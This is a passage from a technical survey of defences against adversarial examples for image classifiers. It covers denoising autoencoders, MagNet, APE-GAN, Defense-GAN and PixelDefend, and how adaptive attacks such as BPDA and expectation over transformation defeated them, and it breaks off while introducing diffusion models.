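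Gu and Rigazio recognised the main weakness of this defence, which is that an autoencoder followed by a classifier is one longer network, and an attacker can compute gradients through all of it. They attacked classifiers combined with an autoencoder trained on attacks, and needed a distortion of 0.038 to 0.051 per pixel, against 0.084 to 0.098 for the classifiers alone. The defence had therefore made the system easier to fool for an attacker who knew about it. They write that the denoising autoencoder has the same problem, but they give no distortions for it.

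They thought the autoencoder adds blind spots of its own because it learns without any knowledge of the classification task. They attributed the denoiser's problem to imperfect training. They concluded that the whole system has to be trained together to be robust, and proposed a classifier with a penalty on how strongly each layer responds to small changes in its input. This raised the distortion an attacker needed to between 0.102 and 0.107, a modest gain that held against attacks on the complete system.

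### MagNet: repair or reject

MagNet, which Meng and Chen published three years later, combines a reconstruction model, called the reformer, with separate detectors. The reformer repairs images that have small perturbations, and the detectors flag images that seem too far from the data manifold to repair. If any detector flags an image, MagNet rejects it. Otherwise, the classifier labels the reformer's output.

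One kind of detector uses the reconstruction error $\|x - r(x)\|$, measured with the L1 or L2 norm. An autoencoder trained on clean images should reproduce them well and unfamiliar images badly, so a large error suggests that an image is adversarial. Meng and Chen set the threshold so that each detector wrongly rejects at most a fixed share of clean validation images, which was 0.1% on MNIST. This rate strongly affects the results, and later users have chosen very different values. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), which uses MagNet as a comparison method, sets it at 15%.

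The other kind of detector compares the classifier's answers before and after reconstruction. Let $P$ be the class probabilities for the image as it arrived, $Q$ those for its reconstruction, and $M$ the average of the two. The detector computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. A perturbation too faint to affect the reconstruction error can still change the answer, and then this detector has a chance of catching it.

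Such differences are hard to see when the classifier is very confident. Suppose a two-class classifier gives raw scores of 20 and 0 before reconstruction, and 10 and 0 afterwards. The probability of the first class is above 0.9999 both times. Meng and Chen therefore divide the raw scores by a number $T$, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. With $T = 10$, the probability of the first class is 0.88 before reconstruction and 0.73 afterwards. For CIFAR-10 they used one detector of the first kind and two of the second, with temperatures of 10 and 40.

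All the autoencoders were tiny and were trained to minimise MSE on clean images. The MNIST reformer had one layer that compressed the image from 784 pixels to 588 numbers. The CIFAR-10 reformer relied on training noise of 0.025 instead of compression, and had three layers of 3 by 3 filters. It had fewer than 300 weights, and each output pixel depended only on the 7 by 7 patch around it, so it could learn how neighbouring pixels tend to vary together but could hardly have learned what a truck looks like.

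### How MagNet scored

Meng and Chen tested ten attacks on each data set. Besides one-step and iterated gradient attacks, they used DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the classifier by a linear one and steps towards the nearest decision boundary, and the attack of Carlini and Wagner, the strongest then available. In its L2 version, this attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2 + c \cdot \max\left(Z_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i,\; -\kappa\right)$$

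where $Z_i$ is the classifier's raw score for class $i$ and $y$ is the true class. The confidence $\kappa$ tells the attack how far a wrong class should beat the true one. With $\kappa = 0$ the attack stops at the decision boundary, while larger values push the image further beyond it, at the price of a larger perturbation. There is also a version for the L0 norm, which counts how many pixels have changed.

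The table gives accuracies in percent. Budgets are on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The last four attacks search for a small perturbation instead of using all of a fixed budget.

| Attack and norm | MNIST budget | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10 budget | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, L-infinity | 0.005 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 0.025 | 46.0 | 99.9 |
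| One-step, L-infinity | 0.010 | 91.1 | 100.0 | 0.050 | 40.5 | 100.0 |
| Iterated, L-infinity | 0.005 | 95.2 | 100.0 | 0.010 | 28.6 | 96.0 |
| Iterated, L-infinity | 0.010 | 72.0 | 100.0 | 0.025 | 11.1 | 99.9 |
| Iterated, L2 | 0.5 | 86.7 | 99.2 | 0.25 | 18.4 | 76.3 |
| Iterated, L2 | 1.0 | 76.6 | 100.0 | 0.50 | 6.6 | 83.3 |
| DeepFool, L-infinity | – | 19.1 | 99.4 | – | 4.5 | 93.4 |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | – | 0.0 | 99.5 | – | 0.0 | 93.7 |
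| Carlini and Wagner, L-infinity | – | 0.0 | 99.8 | – | 0.0 | 83.0 |
| Carlini and Wagner, L0 | – | 0.0 | 92.0 | – | 0.0 | 77.5 |

The defence reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly for MNIST, from 99.4% to 99.1%, but more for CIFAR-10, from 90.6% to 86.8%.

Six of the ten MNIST attacks are weak tests of the defence, because the undefended classifier got at least 72% of the attacked images right. Their L-infinity budgets of 0.005 and 0.010 are far smaller than the 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues allowed on the same data set in the same year. The last four attacks are more informative, and MagNet did very well against them.

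Meng and Chen count an attacked image towards accuracy if MagNet either labels it correctly or rejects it. That is reasonable if a person can check the rejected images, but it means the table does not measure how many perturbations the reformer removed. On CIFAR-10, MagNet scored higher when the attacker was allowed larger perturbations, for example 99.9% instead of 96.0% under the iterated L-infinity attack. Larger perturbations are harder to remove but easier to detect, so the detectors probably account for much of the score.

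Meng and Chen's own breakdown is consistent with this. As they raised the confidence of the Carlini and Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the reformer repaired fewer images and the detectors caught more. Scores dipped at intermediate confidence, where perturbations were too strong for the reformer but too weak for the detectors, though they report that MagNet stayed above 80%. The lowest score in the table, 76.3%, was for the smallest L2 budget, where the perturbations were apparently too faint for the detectors but often survived the reformer.

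### When the attacker has an autoencoder too

When Meng and Chen ran the Carlini and Wagner attack on MagNet's reformer and classifier together, every resulting image fooled the system. They did not claim that MagNet could withstand an attacker who knows everything about it. They argued that no known classifier agrees with human judgement on all images, so there will always be errors for an attacker to find, and a defender can only make them harder to find.

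They proposed keeping several autoencoders and picking one at random for each use. They trained eight on CIFAR-10, with a loss that rewarded both good reconstructions and outputs that differed from the group's average output. The attack could handle only a single network, so they removed the detectors for this test and set the confidence to 0. The table shows accuracy in percent, by the autoencoder the attacker used to compute the perturbations.

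| Attacker's autoencoder | Defender uses the same one | Defender uses one of the other seven | Defender picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 92.1–93.3 | 81.1 |
| B | 0.0 | 92.0–94.0 | 81.4 |
| C | 0.0 | 91.3–93.4 | 80.8 |
| D | 0.0 | 92.2–93.6 | 81.3 |
| E | 0.0 | 90.5–93.3 | 80.3 |
| F | 0.0 | 91.8–94.1 | 81.3 |
| G | 0.1 | 91.0–92.8 | 80.5 |
| H | 0.0 | 92.5–93.9 | 81.7 |

Attacks always worked when they targeted the autoencoder in use and almost never when they targeted a different one. The 81% for random choice follows because the attacker guesses right one time in eight and otherwise fails about 93% of the time. The protection therefore depended on the attacker guessing wrong, and it holds only against attacks aimed at a single autoencoder. Meng and Chen did not test perturbations computed against all eight at once. A confidence of 0 also favours the defence, because an image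 that barely crosses the boundary of one system can easily fall on the correct side of another. Carlini and Wagner soon exploited both gaps in the test with their own attack.

Meng and Chen acknowledged that their good results might only mean that existing attacks were too weak. The next group to test MagNet showed that this was partly true, even when attackers didn't know about the defence.

### Sparse attacks

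Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, kept the oblivious setting and changed only the shape of the perturbation. Their elastic-net attack adds a term to the Carlini and Wagner objective:

$$c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \|\delta\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|\delta\|_1$$

Here $f$ measures how far the classifier is from the wrong answer the attacker wants, with a confidence $\kappa$ as before. With $\beta = 0$ this is the Carlini and Wagner attack. A positive $\beta$ makes the perturbation sparse, with stronger changes to fewer pixels, because after every step the attack cancels any pixel change smaller than $\beta$ and shrinks the others by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a change of 0.05 disappears and a change of 0.5 becomes 0.4.

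Lu and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each data set, at confidences from 0 to 40 on MNIST and from 0 to 100 on CIFAR-10. An attack succeeded if MagNet neither rejected the image nor labelled it correctly. At the confidence with the highest success rate, the Carlini and Wagner attack succeeded on 10% of MNIST images and 52% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 90.2% and 79.8% for the elastic-net attack.

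On CIFAR-10, the successful elastic-net perturbations had a smaller L1 norm than the Carlini and Wagner ones, 2.9 against 3.7, but their L2 norm was more than six times as large. The shape of the perturbation seems to matter, not just its L2 size, because the Carlini and Wagner attack could also make larger perturbations by raising its confidence, and this did not lift its success rate above 52%. The distortions printed for MNIST can't be used to check this, because several of the L1 norms are smaller than the L2 norms of the same perturbations, which is mathematically impossible.

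The training loss was one possible reason for the failure against the elastic-net attack. MSE, like the L2 norm, is based on squared differences, so it may have prepared the autoencoders only for perturbations that are small under that norm. Lu and colleagues retrained them on both data sets with the mean absolute error, which corresponds to the L1 norm. The new autoencoders still stopped Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack and still failed against the elastic-net attack. Both losses compare images pixel by pixel, so the experiment did not test losses that compare the features a classifier extracts from the images.

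They also tried to strengthen MagNet by adding the divergence detectors to the MNIST version and by widening the autoencoders' layers from 3 filters to 256. The wider layers increased the CIFAR-10 reformer from a few hundred weights to about 600,000. The table gives accuracy on clean images and the elastic-net attack's best success rate, in percent.

| Version of MagNet | MNIST, clean accuracy | MNIST, attack success | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack success |
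|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 99.13 | 90.2 | 83.33 | 79.8 |
| Divergence detectors added | 97.75 | 55.6 | – | – |
| 256 filters | 99.24 | 94.3 | 83.40 | 93.7 |
| Both changes | 97.55 | 66.3 | – | – |

The extra detectors helped most, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded. They also raised the share of clean images that MagNet got wrong or rejected from 0.9% to 2.3%. Widening the layers made the best attack more successful, although clean accuracy hardly changed. The two CIFAR-10 versions did equally well on clean images, but attacks failed on 20% of images with one and only 6% with the other.

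On CIFAR-10, widening the layers lowered the elastic-net attack's best success rate from 69.2% to 55.6% at $\beta = 0.001$, where the attack is still close to the Carlini and Wagner one. Wider layers did harm only at larger values of $\beta$, when the perturbations were sparser. This may be because a wider network reproduces sharp local detail more faithfully, and a strong change to a few pixels resembles such detail. Lu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would agree with the theoretical point that accurate reconstruction of clean images is a poor guide to how much of a perturbation a model removes.

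Lu and colleagues also say that they could not reproduce MagNet's published results, although they had its training parameters and Meng's help with the procedure. Meng and Chen reported that MagNet handled more than 80% of Carlini and Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10 at every confidence level, but the retrained version handled only 48% at its worst level. The new CIFAR-10 classifier was also weaker, with 86.9% accuracy before any defence instead of 90.6%, which may explain part of the gap. The comparison between the two attacks is unaffected because both were tested on the same retrained system. However, the gap makes MagNet's original scores seem less reliable as a measure of the method.

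### The denoiser without detectors

*Denoising and Verification Cross-Layer Ensemble Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Chow, Wei and colleagues, 2019) tested denoisers without any detectors, so rejected images could not raise the score. The denoisers had almost the same architecture as MagNet's reformers. For each data set, the researchers trained one denoiser with Gaussian noise and another with salt-and-pepper noise, which sets random pixels to extreme values. The Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.3 on MNIST and only 0.01 on CIFAR-10. They attacked 100 images per data set, using ten attacks on MNIST and eleven on CIFAR-10. The table shows the percentage of attacked images that each denoiser restored, for a selection of attacks. The Carlini and Wagner attacks targeted the label that the classifier ranked second.

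| Attack | MNIST, Gaussian | MNIST, salt-and-pepper | CIFAR-10, Gaussian | CIFAR-10, salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, L-infinity | 82 | 40 | 19 | 34 |
| Carlini and Wagner, L-infinity | 94 | 3 | 21 | 67 |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 89 | 14 | 42 | 75 |
| Carlini and Wagner, L0 | 28 | 63 | 3 | 33 |
| Average over all attacks | 73 | 38 | 39 | 66 |

On MNIST, each denoiser did best against perturbations that resembled its training noise. The Gaussian denoiser removed faint changes spread over many pixels, and the salt-and-pepper denoiser removed strong changes to a few pixels. Even with only 100 images, these differences are too large to be chance. Training on clean images requires no examples of attacks, but the designer's choice of noise still affects which perturbations the denoiser removes best.

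On CIFAR-10, the salt-and-pepper denoiser defended better than the Gaussian denoiser against all eleven attacks. The Gaussian noise was so faint that the network could nearly copy its input. Accuracy on clean images supports this reading, as it fell from 94.8% to 93.0% with the Gaussian denoiser and to 88.4% with the salt-and-pepper denoiser, which removed more of the image as well as more of the perturbation.

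Larger perturbations were sometimes easier to undo. When the L2 version of the Carlini and Wagner attack pushed CIFAR-10 images towards the least likely label instead of the second most likely, the average L2 norm rose from 0.20 to 0.35, but the share of images restored by the Gaussian denoiser also rose, from 42% to 87%. Pushing an image towards an unlikely label may require a precise perturbation that stops working once the denoiser alters it. Chow and colleagues report that none of the denoisers they tried could handle every attack, so they combined several denoisers with several classifiers.

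### Larger images

Most of this evidence comes from images of 28 by 28 or 32 by 32 pixels, but Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders*, included ImageNet photographs of 256 by 256 pixels. They trained denoisers on clean images, with Gaussian noise of random strength added to each example. Their main method adjusts the input in small steps to reduce its reconstruction error, but they also report results from running the classifier directly on the denoiser's output.

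On 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, two versions of an iterated attack cut accuracy to 36.1% and 0.2%. The denoiser raised it to 90.9% and 89.9%, but lowered accuracy on unattacked photographs by 5.4 points. Among the works discussed here, these are the best results on large images for a single pass through a denoising autoencoder trained only on clean images. The scoring was generous, though, because an answer counted as correct if the true label was among the classifier's ten highest-ranked labels out of a thousand. The strength of the attacks is unclear, because the text gives a maximum change of 8 brightness levels out of 255, while the results are labelled 5 and 25. Those labels may be numbers of attack steps, which would explain why the denoiser did almost equally well against both.

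On CIFAR-10 the same approach was much weaker. It raised accuracy under the iterated attack from 0.2% to 36.7%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.4% to 79.0%. On MNIST, with an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the denoiser kept accuracy between 90.7% and 93.4% under four attacks, while Kalaria and colleagues measured between 45% and 69% for MagNet. MagNet again fell far short of its published scores in this re-test, though the budget was ten times as large as any Meng and Chen had used for their one-step attacks on MNIST.

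*Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested the defence on street scenes. The team trained a small plain autoencoder with MSE on 18,135 clean photographs of vehicles, resized to 400 by 400 pixels, and placed it in front of YOLOv5, a network that draws boxes around objects. YOLOv5's score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well it finds objects and how accurately it places the boxes, fell from 0.289 on clean images to 0.164 on perturbed ones. The autoencoder raised it to 0.170, recovering about a twentieth of the loss. Under a strict standard for box position, the autoencoder lowered the score from 0.168 to 0.160, probably because the reconstruction blurred the edges of objects.

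This test was easier than the others in one respect, because the perturbation was Perlin noise, a computer-generated texture that nobody had fitted to the detector. The poor result may be due more to the network, which had a single encoding layer and was trained without noise, than to large images in general. Song and colleagues suggest deeper networks and gradient-based attacks as next steps. In *Beyond Pretrained Features*, You, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a much larger denoiser on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, but they evaluated it with white-box attacks, so their results do not show how well it handles attacks that ignore the denoiser.

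### Why failures count for more than successes

A high score against an oblivious attack shows only that the denoiser removes enough of one fixed perturbation to restore the label. This is useful if the expected threat is a stock of ready-made attacked images, and it shows that a model can undo some attacks without seeing any in training. A low score is stronger evidence, because an attacker who knows nothing about the defence has already beaten it. The elastic-net attack succeeded in this way, so arguing for MagNet's threat model cannot invalidate the result.

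A high score against attacks that ignore the denoiser does not establish security. With Kalaria and colleagues' ImageNet denoiser, the classifier labelled 90% of the photographs correctly under such an attack, but only 13.4% when the attacker computed the perturbation through the denoiser.

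## Tests with attacks that target the reconstruction model

An attacker who knows about the denoiser can treat it and the classifier as a single network and compute perturbations against the pair. Gu and Rigazio recognised this, as did Meng and Chen. Like any classifier that makes mistakes, the combined network has adversarial examples of its own, but experiments are needed to measure how large these perturbations must be and how hard they are to find.

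### Which perturbations get through

If $L(u, y)$ is the classifier's loss on an image $u$ with true label $y$, the loss of the defended system is $L(r(x), y)$. The chain rule gives its gradient:

$$\nabla_x L(r(x), y) = J^\top g, \qquad g = \nabla_u L(u, y)\,\big|_{u = r(x)}$$

Here $J$ is the denoiser's Jacobian, as before, and $g$ is the gradient of the classifier's loss at the reconstructed image. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by about $g \cdot J\delta$, so it does harm when part of it remains after denoising and the classifier is sensitive to that part. An oblivious attack follows the classifier's gradient alone, so it can use most of its perturbation budget in directions that the denoiser suppresses. An adaptive attack follows $J^\top g$, which gives less weight to those directions.

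The earlier two-coordinate example shows the difference. Its classifier adds the first coordinate to eight times the second, and its denoiser multiplies each coordinate by a fixed factor, so together they form another linear classifier with smaller weights. The table gives the smallest L2 change that moves the clean point (1, 0) to the decision boundary.

| Standard deviation of training noise | Weights of the combined classifier | Change needed, attack on the classifier alone | Change needed, attack on the pair |
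|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 1 and 8 | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 and 4 | 0.242 | 0.240 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 and 0.8 | 1.01 | 0.75 |

A denoiser trained with light noise roughly doubles the change an attacker needs to make, and knowing about the denoiser hardly helps the attacker. Heavier training noise gives much greater protection, but a test in which the attacker doesn't know about the denoiser overstates that protection by about a third. Without a denoiser, the best attack points almost entirely in the thin direction, away from the data, but with the heavier noise it points mostly along the data.

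This example favours the defender because the class does not depend on the thin direction. In real images, faint detail can help distinguish one class from another, and a denoiser that removed every change the classifier responds to would also erase the differences between classes.

### Attacks built on copies of MagNet

MagNet's designers claimed security only while the autoencoders' weights stayed secret. Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested that claim in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. Their attacker had full knowledge of the classifier and knew how MagNet worked, but had no access to the defender's 16 autoencoders. The attacker trained 32 others and looked for a single perturbation of each image that would fool the classifier whichever of them reconstructed the image, and would get past copies of the detectors.

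Carlini and Wagner ran this attack on the first 1,000 test images of each data set, aiming for a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any error. It succeeded on 99% of the MNIST images and all of the CIFAR-10 images. With MagNet, the mean L2 change was 2.25 on MNIST, 37% larger than the 1.64 for the undefended classifier, and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, 50% larger than the 0.30 for the undefended classifier. These increases may overstate MagNet's protection, because Carlini and Wagner did not tune the attack and expected tuning to reduce the changes.

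Meng and Chen had found the opposite in their grey-box test, where perturbations computed against one autoencoder failed more than 90% of the time against another. The difference probably comes from the number of copies, because a perturbation that works against 32 autoencoders has to rely on weaknesses they share rather than on quirks of a single network. Carlini and Wagner also required a slightly higher confidence, 1 instead of 0, so that the images would not sit exactly on the decision boundary. They did not test the two changes separately.

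The chain rule offers a likely explanation for why the defender's secret gave so little protection. The attacker can compute $g$ from the classifier and lacks only the Jacobian of the autoencoder in use. Autoencoders with the same design, training images and loss learn similar functions, so the attacker can get a good estimate of that Jacobian from their own copies. Meng and Chen had compared their random choice of autoencoder to a cryptographic key, but unlike with keys, an attacker can learn a good deal about one autoencoder from others trained in the same way.

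### The training noise was larger than the attack

Meng and Chen trained MagNet's CIFAR-10 autoencoders with Gaussian noise that had a standard deviation of 0.025. Across an image's 3,072 values, this noise has a typical L2 length of $0.025 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.39$, about three times the successful perturbations' mean length of 0.45. The size of the perturbations therefore cannot explain the failure.

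Their direction explains this. Random noise spreads its length over 3,072 perpendicular directions, with a standard deviation of only 0.025 along each. A perturbation of length 0.45 lies entirely along one direction, where it equals 18 standard deviations of the noise. Gaussian noise would go that far in a given direction less than once in $10^{70}$ draws, so nothing similar occurred in the autoencoder's training.

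More training noise would make such a perturbation less unusual. For 0.45 to be only two standard deviations, the noise would need a standard deviation of 0.225 per value, or about 57 brightness levels out of 255. But noise that strong would hide much of the detail in a 32 by 32 image, and the denoiser would blur it.

Carlini and Wagner also attacked classifiers trained directly on clean images with Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10), without a denoiser in front. Their attack fooled these classifiers every time, but the mean L2 change rose from 2.04 to 2.66 on MNIST and from 0.56 to 0.66 on CIFAR-10. Random noise in training gave a modest benefit both here and in MagNet, though the relative increases here, 30% and 18%, were somewhat smaller than MagNet's. Only the relative increases are comparable, because the two tests used different networks.

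### Denoisers trained on attacks

An obvious response is to give up clean-only training and train the reconstruction model on the perturbations it will have to remove. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017) did this in *APE-GAN*, training a network to turn images altered by one-step attacks back into clean ones. The training loss combined MSE with a loss from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell reconstructions from real clean images. On images attacked with Carlini and Wagner's L2 method, computed against the classifier without the defence, APE-GAN cut the error rate from 100% to 1.5% on MNIST and from 100% to 30.5% on CIFAR-10.

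When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack on APE-GAN and the classifier together, it succeeded on every image. The mean L2 change rose only from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST, and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10. Reconstruction moved the attacked images further from the originals, from a mean distance of 4.3 to 5.8. Faint lines in the attacked images became stronger in the output, so the network was amplifying the perturbations it was supposed to remove. Both distances are larger than the mean changes reported for either data set, and Carlini and Wagner do not state their scale, so only their ratio is informative.

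APE-GAN's failure shows that training on some attacks is not enough, though it does not show how a clean-trained denoiser would behave. The important factor seems to be whether the training attacks take the reconstruction model into account. In *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2019) left the classifier fixed and trained only the autoencoder in front of it. Throughout training, they computed new perturbations through both networks and trained the autoencoder so that the classifier would still give the right label.

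On MNIST, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, Li and colleagues' system kept 94.8% accuracy under PGD computed against the whole system, and 82.7% under Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which they had not used in training. A denoiser without the repeated adversarial training scored 1.3% and 0% in these tests. A network in front of a fixed classifier can therefore provide real protection, at least on MNIST, and the composite-classifier argument does not rule this out. But Li and colleagues obtained that protection by training on adversarial perturbations, which clean-only training leaves out.

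### Generative models as purifiers

Other researchers kept to clean images and replaced the autoencoder with a stronger model of the data. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a generative adversarial network, which trains a generator $G$ to turn random codes into realistic images while a second network tries to tell them from real ones. To purify an image $x$, Defense-GAN searches for the code $z$ that minimises

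$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

and passes $G(z)$ to the classifier. The search takes 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting codes. An autoencoder can return an image that still contains a perturbation, but Defense-GAN can only return images that the generator is able to produce.

A longer search improves accuracy under attack only up to a point. In tests on MNIST with one-step attacks made on a substitute classifier, accuracy rose from 79.6% with 25 steps to 93.3% with 400, then fell to 90.8% with 1,600. Accuracy on clean images kept rising throughout. Samangouei and colleagues explain that a long search starts to reproduce parts of the perturbation, even though the generator was trained only on clean images.

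Defense-GAN achieved much better white-box results than any autoencoder had. Across four MNIST classifiers and three attacks, accuracy was between 91.6% and 98.9% with Defense-GAN and between 2.1% and 19.1% with its developers' version of MagNet. The developers thought the search protected the system because an attacker would have to calculate gradients back through all 200 steps.

*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) used a PixelCNN, a network that predicts the probability of each pixel value from the pixels before it, and trained it only on clean images. The defence goes through an image value by value and replaces each with the most probable value within a fixed range, which was 16 brightness levels on CIFAR-10. This approximates a search for the most probable image near the input, which would take too long to do exactly.

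On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack in the PixelDefend paper reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy to 0% by changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels. PixelDefend raised this to 46% but reduced accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%. The paper's headline figure of 70% comes from a version that also used an adversarially trained classifier and set one threshold with knowledge of the likely attacks. All these attacks targeted only the classifier.

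Song, Nowozin and colleagues tried to attack the PixelCNN purifier and the classifier together. The attack took about ten hours for 100 images and left them unaltered, because the gradients shrank to almost zero as they passed back through the purifier. The researchers also argued that, because the two models were trained separately, a perturbation that fools one should rarely fool the other.

In another of their measurements, random changes of up to 8 brightness levels also made CIFAR-10 images much less probable under the PixelCNN, but the classifier's accuracy only fell from 92% to 87%. This weakens the usual manifold argument, because it shows that an image can move away from the clean data without being misclassified. Low probability alone therefore does not explain why adversarial perturbations work.

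### When a failed attack means little

A gradient attack can fail because no harmful perturbation exists within the budget, or because the gradient does not help the attacker find one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named the second problem "obfuscated gradients" in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A defence's design can cause it by including a step with no derivative, such as PixelDefend's choice of the most probable value, by making random choices that change the gradient each time, or by using a computation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

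A defence's own results can show signs of the problem. An attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed, because the attacker could replace the whole image. Yet Athalye and colleagues point out that the unlimited L2 attack on Defense-GAN caused errors on at most 30% of images, and on fewer than 5% for the strongest classifier. An attacker with full access should also do at least as well as one without it. In Samangouei and colleagues' MNIST tests, one-step attacks with a budget of 0.3 left accuracy at 88% to 94% when computed on a substitute classifier, but at 96% to 99% when computed with full access. Full access made the attacks less effective against all four classifiers, which suggests that the gradients were unreliable.

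To get around a missing or useless derivative, Athalye and colleagues use backward-pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attack runs the real purifier to obtain $r(x)$, so it always knows how the defended system responds. Only when it computes the gradient does it replace the purifier with a simpler function, in this case the identity:

$$\nabla_x L(r(x), y) \approx \nabla_u L(u, y)\,\big|_{u = r(x)}$$

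This amounts to replacing $J$ with the identity matrix. The approximation is reasonable because a purifier has to return clean images nearly unchanged, so $r(x) \approx x$. This property preserves accuracy on clean images, but it also gives the attacker a usable gradient.

The Jacobian $J$ of an ideal denoiser is the covariance matrix of the clean image given the noisy one, divided by the noise variance. Covariance matrices are positive semidefinite, so $g \cdot Jg$ is never negative. To a first approximation, a small step along $g$ therefore never lowers the defended loss, though it can be an inefficient way to raise it.

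Randomness requires a different correction. If the defender draws a random purifier $r_t$ for each image, the gradient for one draw may be a poor guide to the next. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, targets the average loss instead, using the fact that

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_t\left[L(r_t(x), y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\nabla_x L(r_t(x), y)\right]$$

The attacker estimates the right-hand side by averaging over several draws. Carlini and Wagner had used much the same idea against MagNet, attacking 32 autoencoders at once.

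Athalye and colleagues applied both methods to image quilting, which rebuilds an ImageNet photograph from small patches of clean images, chosen partly at random. Like a denoiser trained only on clean images, quilting needs no adversarial examples. It belonged to a group of image transformations, the best of which had kept over 60% accuracy in their designers' tests. The attack reduced the strongest transformation to 0% accuracy at the smallest perturbation budget the designers had considered.

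Diffusion models use random draws and a long chain of steps, both of which make them harder to test. An ordinary denoising autoencoder is smooth, makes no random draws and runs only once, so an attacker can use its true gradient, as Carlini and Wagner did with MagNet. The generative defences may have looked stronger than autoencoders partly because they were harder to test.

### What remained of the generative defences

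Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%. Its designers had reported 46% at the same budget of 8 brightness levels. Athalye and colleagues used a newer version of the PixelCNN, so they did not attack exactly the same system, but that change is unlikely to explain so large a drop. The PixelCNN and the classifier failed together, despite the hope that separately trained networks would rarely do so. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

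Defense-GAN resisted better because its projection onto the generator's images was imperfect. Athalye and colleagues searched among those images for one that was close to a given MNIST digit but received the wrong label. They found one every time, at a mean distance 1.46 times that needed to fool the undefended classifier. A perfect projection would leave such an image unchanged, and the classifier would mislabel it. The idea behind the defence therefore fails even with a perfect generator and search, because the classifier makes on-manifold errors of the kind that Stutz and colleagues studied.

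The actual search is imperfect, however. When given one of these images, it usually returned a slightly different one, which the classifier often no longer mislabelled. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA against the actual search and reduced accuracy to 55%, with L2 changes of up to about 4, nearly twice the mean size of the changes that had defeated the idealised version. They attacked seven defences with obfuscated gradients and completely circumvented all but this one.

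Li and colleagues later repeated the BPDA test with their own copy of Defense-GAN. Their copy had 92.2% accuracy on clean MNIST digits, 44.0% under PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, and 36.5% under Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. Some robustness remained, but less than half of what the first tests had indicated. The errors of an inexact search are also a doubtful basis for security, because a better search would bring the system closer to the idealised version, which failed every time.

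### Would a real attacker know enough?

Defenders can reply that these tests assume an unrealistically well-informed attacker. A company does not have to publish its denoiser, and few attackers will know its weights. The designers of image quilting similarly suggested to Athalye and colleagues that their defence may be stronger when the attacker lacks complete information about it.

The attack on MagNet undermines part of this reply, because it succeeded at least 99% of the time without the defender's weights. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend testing claims of grey-box security with perturbations computed on a copy of the defence, not on the undefended classifier. The defender would have to keep the model's type and training method secret as well as its weights. Athalye and colleagues consider such secrecy unrealistic and argue that a convincing test should at least give the attacker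 the design, the training method and the ability to send queries.

Attackers with even less knowledge can still succeed. Lu and colleagues' sparse perturbations got past MagNet without taking it into account. In Samangouei and colleagues' MNIST tests, an attacker started with only 150 real images, trained a substitute classifier on labels obtained through queries, and made one-step perturbations with a budget of 0.3. Accuracy with MagNet fell to between 46% and 76%, and in one of the eight combinations of classifier and substitute it was lower than without MagNet. Accuracy with Defense-GAN was at least 88% in the same tests.

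The reply is most convincing when the attacker can't build a good copy of the defended system. Carlini and Wagner's attacker knew the classifier's weights and had the same public data sets as the defender. Their result does not show how well the attack would transfer to a system whose classifier, training images and type of purifier were all private.

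## Evaluations of diffusion models trained on clean images

MagNet's denoisers were tiny, so their failure did not show how well a far more capable model could do with the same clean-only training. Evaluations of diffusion models test this. Like denoising autoencoders, diffusion models learn from clean images and random noise, but they cover every noise level from faint grain to pure static and usually remove the noise in many small steps.

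### A denoiser for every noise level

Training takes a clean image $x_0$, picks a step $t$, usually between 1 and 1,000, and mixes the image with Gaussian noise $z$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,z$$

The number $a_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, so $x_t$ changes gradually from the clean image to pure noise. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$, and outputs an estimate $\hat{z}$ of the noise. Training minimises the squared error of that estimate. An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the clean image, because

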